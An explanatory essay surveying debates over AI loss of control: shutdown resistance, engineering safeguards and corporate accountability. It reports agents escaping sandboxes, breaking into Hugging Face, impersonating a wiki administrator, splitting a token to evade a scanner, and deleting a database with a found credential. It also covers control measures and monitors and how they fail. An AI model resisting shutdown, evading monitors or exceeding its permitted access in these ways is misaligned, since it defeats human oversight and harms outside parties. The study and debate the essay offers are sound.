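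The multiplication depends on a strong assumption, that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax it only partly, by letting the agent generalise perfectly within a group of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. People generalise far more than that. An engineer who knows that blackouts are bad doesn't need a list of a billion blackouts, and a model trained on human writing may not need one either. So the proof shows that a safe objective can be impossibly long to specify, but it doesn't show that this is true for real systems. Marklund and colleagues also derive a milder remedy than halting development. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, a system can do some good with a suitable objective that contains very little information about what people want, if it pursues that objective weakly enough.

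### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system that neglected things might also stop its owner from switching it off and trying again. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he asked his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Although its goal includes neither survival nor theft, a sufficiently capable robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, because an unplugged robot wins no games. It would also try to get more computing power to help it win, by breaking into other machines if necessary.

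The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, from 2003, has the same structure and is much better known. A machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it predicts that it will make 100 million if it keeps running and 1 million if its owner switches it off tomorrow. It can then expect to make 99 million more by keeping her away from the switch. If it becomes capable enough, it turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips or paperclip factories.

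Wiener's bottle factory also made too much, but its owner could have stopped it on any visit. If the factory's controller could predict a visit and its consequences, hiding the full warehouse would let it make more bottles. A system that benefits from avoiding correction also benefits from hiding the need for it, so resistance to correction and late discovery of the problem occur together.

Omohundro's conclusion was more hopeful than that of many people who cite him. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, describes these tendencies as present "unless explicitly counteracted", so engineers might be able to counteract them. In the talk, he called it hopeless to keep such systems from improving themselves and wanted people to design them carefully instead. Direct evidence of these tendencies is still limited. Neth reports some signs that current language models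 resist shutdown, but notes that it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

### How the argument reached the public

Some people who spread these ideas wanted the machines built. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the war, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each machine would design a better one, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good usually leave that sentence out. They also tend to drop his condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us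 how to keep it under control". Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, according to his friend and assistant Leslie Pendleton.

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in Wired magazine in April 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species (Joy, 2000, *Why the future doesn't need us*). He traced his alarm to a chance meeting in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. As Kurzweil described it, Joy mainly feared technologies that copy themselves, a different danger from a machine with a badly chosen objective.

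Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument about objectives to a wide audience in 2014. That year the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk both warned publicly about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, studies this danger. Its *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) says that Hawking's and Musk's remarks seem to have drawn heavily on the book.

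Critics responding to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier held the misconceptions. Lanier thought the fear resembled a religion. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) imagined cheap drones that fly around killing people. He argued that it makes no difference whether terrorists or an algorithm send them out, so society should control the drones and forget about the algorithm. This advice is sensible for drones but harder to follow when a system can act through any computer it can reach, because there is no single device to control. Lanier also said no algorithm was good enough to run such an attack, which was fair in 2014.

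The warnings carried more weight after Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" is superintelligence, AI that can outperform people at nearly all mental tasks.

### Three letters, and what their signatories wanted

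The first of three widely signed letters, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came out on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. During the pause, the laboratories were to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Other AI development could continue. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* reported that Musk, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had all signed. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and later reached 31,810. No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company in July.

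On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, which was easy for them to do because the statement doesn't call on anyone to stop anything.

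In the third letter, published on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters. Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed again. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the count on the institute's website has since passed 134,000.

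Signatories disagree about what the statement demands. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. The text allows both readings. The prohibition could last five years or forever, because the text sets conditions for lifting it but doesn't specify who decides whether they have been met.

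Supporters of a conditional slowdown would let development continue as evidence of safety comes in. The 2023 pause letter took this position, as did a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 AI company staff asked the US government to back an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. Yudkowsky, who wants a ban, refused to sign the pause letter because it asked for too little. He called in Time magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs.

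In *When AI goes rogue* (The Star, 2026; first published by The New York Times), Soares describes getting AI to care about humanity as an engineering problem that people can solve with enough time. He wants a global agreement to slow development because he thinks the race between companies, and between the United States and China, leaves too little time. So the two groups mostly disagree about how much development has to stop while researchers work on the problem.

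### Do AI systems have lasting goals?

The main objection to the argument is that it assumes lasting, coherent goals, which present systems may lack. Omohundro's robot has a goal that covers every chess game it might ever play. A chatbot can argue for a policy in one conversation and against it in the next, and it keeps no information between conversations unless its developer has added a memory. Such a system has no obvious reason to stay switched on. Neth notes that it is controversial even to model AI systems as maximising a utility function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is.

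Omohundro argued that systems with inconsistent preferences tend to become consistent. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel without ending up anywhere better. A rival who noticed could charge him $10 for each leg, or $30 a lap. Inconsistent preferences are therefore a disadvantage in competition, and Omohundro expected a self-modifying system to remove them before anyone exploited them.

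Consistency alone does not imply that a system will resist being stopped, because it places almost no limit on what the system prefers. A robot can be perfectly consistent whether it ranks stopping when told to above everything else or has paperclips as its only goal. The argument for resistance works only if the system cares more about future results than about obeying.

A better reply is that companies are training systems to pursue results. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that score outcomes from objectives that score the actions themselves, as when a model learns to imitate people. Imitation can't easily produce a cure for cancer, because nobody knows how to cure it. A company that wants a cure has to reward the result and let the system find the method. So even if present systems are too incoherent for the argument to apply to them, companies have a commercial incentive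 to build ones it does apply to.

A short-lived goal can also cause trouble. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to do well on a test, and that was enough to keep them going for days. Soares told The New York Times that such agents will "grab useful resources" when it suits their purposes. Here the resource was internet access, and he expects agents to seek energy, computing power and the help of trusting people later.

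The break-in is good evidence that a temporary goal can lead a system to get past the barriers around it. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of Soares's forecast, in which AI replaces humans as the smartest species on the planet. Some of the agents refused to take part, which would be unexpected if they all shared one stable goal. An agent whose goal ends with its test has no reason to hide afterwards or to prepare for the next attempt to correct it. People would lose control permanently only if some systems had goals that outlasted a task, or if a single task ran long enough, with enough resources, to cause irreversible damage before it ended.

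## The view that these are faults engineers can correct

The second camp in the debate expects people to notice and fix a system's faults long before the damage becomes irreversible. It includes some eminent researchers and, with growing reservations, the companies that build the systems. Its members accept that machines do things nobody wanted. But like Samuel, who traced a machine's aims back to its programmer, they see a bad result as a design fault that people can correct.

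### LeCun's built-in limits

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but doesn't share their alarm. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) proposed machines that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". Such a machine would predict the results of each possible plan, score them, and carry out the plan with the best score. The score would measure how well a plan did the task and whether it stayed within limits, or guardrails, that the designers had built in.

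In the earlier example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. Suppose it loses one point for each second it takes and 1,000 points for breaking something. The direct route takes 10 seconds and breaks the vase, so the robot would lose 1,010 points. A detour takes 15 seconds, so it would lose only 15. The robot takes the detour even if it has never broken a vase. If it scratches the floor, the designers can add a penalty for scratches.

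Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a 2025 event, reports that LeCun expects such systems to be safe by construction. That requires the robot to predict the damage and the designers to have listed it, the difficulty Amodei and colleagues raised in 2016. LeCun answers that nobody has to get the list right the first time. In his view, engineers never "solved" the safety of turbojets or cars either, but kept refining them. The larger problem is that today's chatbots and coding agents don't work this way. Their developers mostly train limits into them, and the systems don't check every plan against a separate list of harms.

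LeCun is confident about today's systems too. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported his remarks in Seoul on 12 October in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. LeCun said that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception is a big one because breaking into computers is a software skill.

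Yann LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in were "totally preventable". He said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He is right about the sandboxes, but "exactly" is too strong, because one agent had noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope. The leaky sandboxes also explain only how the agents got out, not why they looked for a way out.

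### Putting the safety outside the model

The fullest statement of this camp's case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It puts less weight on the machine's objective. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely.

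Narayanan and Kapoor divide loss of control into two steps. First a capable system gains power, and then people lose control of how it uses that power. People who fear superintelligence generally doubt that anyone can block the first step, so they concentrate on giving the system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first step by restricting what a system can reach, however clever it is.

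People who hold this view borrow tools from older kinds of engineering to limit the harm a fault can do. For example, under the rule of "least privilege", an agent that pays a company's invoices can reach the invoice account but not the payroll. A "circuit breaker" stops the agent once it has paid out $50,000 in a day, and the bank holds each payment for 24 hours so that a clerk can reverse it. If the company rewards the agent for clearing invoices quickly, the agent might start paying fraudulent ones. Even if nobody had foreseen this, the company would lose at most $50,000 a day, and nothing if the clerk noticed in time.

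Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action. They argue that the reviewer would end up approving actions without really checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on gradual adoption. In reply to Bostrom's paperclip machine, they imagine asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer to a machine that takes every instruction literally, but a weaker one to a machine that behaves well on errands because it recognises that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", since developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. Whether those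 methods will still work as AI systems become more capable is an open research question.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophe from a misdirected AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the risk is zero. It draws a comparison with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The true odds were either 0 or 100%, and further observation settled which. The comparison supports doing the research, but it doesn't show what to do in the meantime, or that the research will produce an answer before a catastrophe could happen.

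The incidents of 2026 changed some of Kapoor and Narayanan's views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This is a serious concession, because gradual adoption does not protect anyone from a system that escapes while its maker is still testing it. They maintain that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but say that controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved problem. They also think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did.

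### Learning from each release

AI developers make a related argument for releasing systems in stages. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the company's later explanation of why it changed course. OpenAI argues that if powerful AI arrives as a series of gradually better systems, developers can make the next one safe by learning from the current one, whereas people could only practise for a single jump. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, disputes this history, saying that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages too and that its caution was not excessive, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*.

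OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full round of correction. Staff were trying out an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. They told it to post an experiment's results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them publicly. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and uploaded the results to the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up at such barriers.

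OpenAI paused access to the model and turned this and other failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained them to remember better. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored access for a limited number of staff.

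Several imperfect safeguards can achieve a lot together. Suppose that a model attempts something forbidden in 100 out of 100,000 tasks, that retraining prevents 90 of those attempts, and that a monitor catches nine of the remaining ten. Only one gets through. But this assumes that the monitor catches the attempts that survive retraining as reliably as it would catch the others. If the surviving attempts are the best disguised, it might catch only five of the ten. In one such case at OpenAI, a scanner blocked a model from using an access token, and the model split the token into two disguised pieces to get it past the scanner.

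Developers can also look for faults before a release. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method in which OpenAI replays earlier conversations using a new model to estimate how it will behave after launch.

After the break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still defended learning by releasing systems. 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that on 18 November he called the incidents learning experiences and said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. He had set a limit in October, saying that the world must accept some "bad things" but not catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). By the end of November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their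 systems become, with safeguards required before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That moves OpenAI closer to the people who want a conditional slowdown.

### Why people compare AI to aircraft

Aircraft are this camp's favourite example, because flying is inherently dangerous and engineers made it very safe without first finding a general theory of safety. They relied on several layers of rules. As Lawfare notes, the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aeroplane before it flies, and other rules cover who may fly it, how to maintain it and where it can land. After a crash, investigators who work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer look for the cause and publish what they find. Regulators can then order every airline that flies the same aircraft to make any necessary repairs.

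An airline can't keep a plane crash secret, but the only evidence of an AI incident may be in the developer's own computer logs. In one case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026), writing in Techdirt, says OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites two more incidents that came to light late, an attack on the software service RubyGems in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. It warns that even Europe's reporting duty has important gaps. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested public reporting modelled on aviation, according to Gizchina's *Sam Altman Says AI Accidents Are Unavoidable* (2026).

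Aircraft and AI models also differ in how long they stay in use. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash remains useful for years. AI developers replace their models much more often, and the new model may fail in a new way. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that standards can lag years behind a technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the comparison has limits, since they expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did best, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. Everyone could see the accidents and who had caused them. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media companies have done through their feeds, so careless companies in that industry faced much milder consequences.

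### Faults that nobody catches in time

The main objection to this view is that people can correct only the faults they notice and survive. Some faults may go unnoticed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes the most dangerous case as losing control so gradually that nobody realises until it is too late. Others may be irreversible, like the first mistake of Wiener's war machine. Even the GitHub upload was partly irreversible. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. That method was harmless, but OpenAI could not have recalled a dangerous one either.

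Even if AI's effects are gradual at first, they may not stay gradual. *AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from observing that these effects arrive slowly to concluding that AI is like earlier technologies.

Competition makes all this worse by shortening the time for tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times investigation reporting that two employees told executives the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. This is more awkward for the second camp than an undetectable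 fault would be, because people noticed the problem while it was small and didn't fix it, though they could have.

An organisation can also become less careful when small faults cause no disaster. The programmer Simon Willison repeats a comparison with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after NASA had grown used to warning signs on earlier flights. Companies that trust an unreliable system may likewise relax their checks because "it worked last time".

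McKee (2026) proposes in *Who Can Say No?* that companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. If a company released a model every two months and needed three months to check each one, after a year it would have released six models and checked four.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that competition has undermined safety in many industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and that the race ended once regulation made companies pay for the harm they caused. Altman has promised restraint. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he wants safety, not business pressure, to set OpenAI's pace. Regulation is the stronger reply, because a promise is easy to make and the executives in the Times's account chose the schedule.

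Narayanan and Kapoor answer the worry about unnoticed faults by arguing that society can make more of them survivable. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call for better defences in hospitals, schools and power grids. These defences would help whether an attack came from a criminal or a runaway agent. They admit that the US government has done little of this so far.

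Both replies depend on having time to correct the faults. Steamboat boilers killed many passengers before Congress regulated them effectively, but each explosion destroyed only one boat. The second camp has to assume that AI's early accidents will be similarly limited, which the first camp doubts.

### What this view predicts

If the second camp is right, rates of unwanted behaviour should fall when developers work on them, and stay down as systems become more capable. The improvement should also appear in ordinary use, because a model that had learned to recognise tests would improve only on tests. Incidents would still occur, but people would contain them before they caused serious harm, and the kinds of escape that engineers have fixed would become rarer.

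This view would be weaker if cheating rose despite sustained efforts to prevent it, or if outsiders kept discovering incidents months after they began. A drop in reported incidents would prove little by itself, since companies could simply be reporting fewer of them.

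## The view that companies, not machines, are responsible

The third camp thinks asking whether machines will escape human control distracts from the people who control them now. People at OpenAI decided to test how well its agents could hack, chose which safeguards to relax, and left the agents running for days without proper monitoring. On this view, anyone who says the agents "went rogue" hides those decisions. The argument is older than AI agents, and its best-known early advocate came to it after writing a very simple program.

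### What people saw in ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum designed an early computerised banking system before he came to MIT (ben-Aaron, 1985, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*). In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation in English. In his 1966 paper *ELIZA*, he compared the program to the Eliza of *Pygmalion* because a "teacher" could keep improving its language.

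In its best-known version, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for a keyword in each sentence and rearranged the user's words according to a fixed rule. If someone typed "I am unhappy at work", a rule for "I am" could put the rest of the sentence into a template and print "How long have you been unhappy at work?" The rule would treat "I am a teapot" the same way, because it did not depend on what the rest of the sentence meant.

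The reactions to ELIZA shocked Weizenbaum. According to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, people wanted private conversations with the program, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed that it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. His secretary, who had watched him write it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He later wrote that he had not realised that a short exposure to such a program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in *The Creator Who Turned Against His Creation*).

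In a passage from the 1960s, reproduced in *How ELIZA's Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility*, Weizenbaum observed that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output. He called whoever reads that output the "ultimately responsible human interpreter". If people could mistake ELIZA's rearranged sentences for understanding, they could also mistake a printout for good judgment.

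### Decisions that people should keep

Weizenbaum developed the argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). His first claim was that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as sentencing a defendant or treating a psychiatric patient, even if computers could do them. He granted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but he thought nobody should accept a judgment about a person from something that had not lived a human life.

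Wiener's bottle factory would have worked well with a better objective, but Weizenbaum's objection would remain even if the objective were perfect. This makes his objection harder to answer. It is also harder to accept, because a defendant might prefer an accurate program to a tired judge, and Weizenbaum needed to explain why the defendant would be wrong.

His second claim was that blaming the computer lets people avoid responsibility. One of his examples was the secret American bombing of Cambodia. The Pentagon had set up its computers to turn reports of strikes there into false reports of strikes elsewhere, and an admiral later complained that the military had become slaves to computers. The computers had done what officers set them up to do, so the issue was the officers' responsibility, not whether the computers had escaped control.

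Responsibility was easy to assign in the Cambodia case, because somebody wanted the false reports. Weizenbaum also discussed large programs that many people had patched over many years, until nobody understood them. Perhaps nobody wanted a particular result from such a program, but somebody still chose to rely on it. He also rejected the idea that technology develops inevitably, calling it "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience".

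### The reply to the pause letter

Nearly half a century later, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) made a similar argument against the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had co-written a well-known 2021 paper that compared language models to parrots because the models put words together by probability without understanding them. The pause letter cited that paper, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and the four disliked being associated with the letter.

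The letter had asked whether "we" should "risk loss of control of our civilization" (reproduced in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). Gebru and colleagues answered that AI was already doing harm and that identifiable companies were responsible for it. Companies had taken artists' work to train their models, and workers had developed post-traumatic stress from filtering the models' outputs. Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed none of this because it was about imagined "powerful digital minds".

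They thought such language was itself harmful because people who believe there is a mind behind a chatbot trust its answers too readily and blame the wrong party when something goes wrong. They wrote, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media, and answer for what their products produce.

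Despite the tone of the dispute, both sides wanted watermarks on synthetic media and objected to leaving major decisions to unelected technology executives. But Gebru and colleagues rejected the idea that society could only choose how fast the AI race went. They described the race as a series of decisions that companies make for profit. A six-month pause would slow the race but leave the same companies in charge afterwards.

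The word "imaginary" is the weak part of their reply. Present harms don't make future ones unreal, and by July 2026 AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she signed the statement. She had also moved closer to the first camp by then. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people increase as users hand over more control to an agent. Their conclusion is nearly as strict as anything in the pause letter, but it is based on how much control people choose to give away rather than on digital minds.

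### The quarrel over "rogue"

In 2026 much of this argument turned into a dispute about the word "rogue". Ahmed (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *‘Going rogue’* that if the public thinks agents act autonomously, "human responsibility for what is being built dissipates". He quoted the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who calls this "accountability laundering" and compares it to a shell game. The designer, the company that deploys a system, its business client and the final user can each blame someone else.

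Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, now works at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says the word helps OpenAI by excusing its neglect of basic engineering and making its products look unstoppable.

In Ireland, a reader wrote in a letter to The Irish Times of 19 September, *AI acceleration* (2026), that language models are machines and not "some sort of disobedient animal". Ten days later, the newspaper's letter of the day was *Owners and designers of AI agents should be held accountable by law* (2026). On 1 October it ran a column, *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026), which argued that agents act within parameters set by people, who therefore have to set them correctly.

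In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, the essayist Eryk Salvaggio tries to identify the decisions by OpenAI that led to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He points out that OpenAI gave the agents 898 hacking puzzles, 198 of which no model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had also connected the agents to a program that fetched software from the internet, and they found a way out through it. Salvaggio grants that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but he thinks people who build a pinball machine should know where the ball can go.

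The percentages are good evidence that the design of the test mattered. But Salvaggio overstates when he writes that OpenAI turned off all the safety mechanisms, since OpenAI describes the models as working under "reduced safeguards".

The journalist Eoin Higgins goes further in *There are no "rogue" AI agents* (2026), arguing that "rogue" implies breaking a rule, and that OpenAI doesn't appear to have forbidden its agents to hack. He was writing about agents that got into Australian and American government databases while collecting information. His main evidence is a post in which Sam Altman mentioned a review of the agents' "use of internet access", which gives little information about what rules the agents had. Even if Higgins is right about those cases, his argument doesn't apply to the Hugging Face case, because the models there got around controls OpenAI had set up to keep them off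 the internet.

People can reject the word "rogue" and still take the incidents seriously. In Techdirt, Glyn Moody called the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism, meaning that it gives human traits to something that isn't human. In the same article, he worried about agents that had impersonated a wiki administrator by replacing one letter of the administrator's name with a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

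The critics also disagree about what the machines did. The social scientist Hannes Cools told NPR, in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, that the system had followed specific instructions. The computer scientist Cal Newport blames unpredictability. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, he compares OpenAI to someone who straps a weed trimmer to a dog, hoping it will tidy the garden. If the dog jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars, he argues, the owner can't complain that it went rogue.

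OpenAI is at fault on either account. If the agents followed instructions, the company gave bad ones, and if nobody could predict what they would do, it was reckless to leave them unattended with hacking tools. Newport's account fits the Hugging Face case better, since one agent had noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope.

### Two claims that don't depend on each other

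These writers often claim both that machines have no intentions and that companies are liable for what their machines do. The second claim doesn't depend on the first. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke asks readers to imagine that overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face. Interns have intentions, but people would still blame OpenAI.

Courts have long been able to hold an employer liable for harm that an employee does on the job, and a manufacturer liable for a boiler that explodes. The victim can recover money in both cases, even though only the employee has a mind, so a judge doesn't have to decide whether an AI agent "wanted" anything. According to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, already refuses to treat agents as independent actors.

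Even if machines have no intentions, it does not follow that the companies that make them are responsible for the harm they cause. Lightning has no intentions either, and nobody is liable for it. If an agent is only software and nobody could have foreseen its behaviour, its maker may even have a defence against a charge of negligence. To show negligence, the critics need evidence of what the company knew or ought to have known, such as the warnings that OpenAI employees gave before July.

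The critics would take a risk by resting their case on the machines' lack of a mind. Whether machines have minds is still an open question, and if they turned out to have them, the case for liability could appear to fail. Banning human-like language about the machines may also make them harder to predict. The neuroscientist Anil Seth compares agents following their code to water running downhill, but few people who thought of them that way would have expected them to recruit each other and hand out assignments, as investigators found they did. In Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says it is extremely hard to describe the incident without human-like language.

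Goedecke proposes treating agents as if they had intentions when that helps explain their behaviour, much as people say a chess program is trying to protect its king. Someone can talk this way and still hold the company responsible.

### When the law knows whom to charge

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) says in *They can book trips and manage work projects* that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but that harder questions arise "when delegation becomes loss of control".

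Responsibility for an ordinary mistake can be simple to assign, as a Canadian case from 2024 shows. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The case was simple because the passenger knew which company he was dealing with and his loss could be measured in money.

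Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. Brinsa describes an accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's main database. PocketOS could blame Cursor or Anthropic, and those companies could ask why the token was in that file.

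*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, recommends that at least one human or organisation be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so that somebody always has a reason to prevent it. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the law still has important gaps in accountability, especially for the companies that develop the models.

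A badly designed rule could also put the blame on the wrong human. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns that companies which name one employee as the "owner" of an agent may put the blame on someone who did not design it and could hardly have stopped it. The article also describes a Harvard proposal to classify agents the way medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever actually controls the agent.

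### Blame comes after the damage

People who fear loss of control object that the third camp is answering a different question, because a lawsuit can't stop an agent that is already inside somebody's servers and acting against everyone's wishes.

One reason to hold OpenAI responsible is that it could still have stopped the agents in July. *On the Loose*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that they reached the internet but kept running on OpenAI's own computers, so somebody could have "pulled the plug". Nobody did so in time because nobody at OpenAI knew what was happening, and better monitoring was the company's job.

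The more general answer is that liability changes what companies build before anything goes wrong. Suppose that monitoring a test costs $2 million and prevents any break-in, while an unmonitored test has a 5% chance of doing $100 million of damage to outsiders. The average damage is then $5 million per test. Whether monitoring saves the company money depends on who pays and on how often victims find out who was responsible:

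| Who pays for the damage | Company's average bill without monitoring | Cost of monitoring | Cheaper choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victims | $0 | $2 million | Don't monitor |
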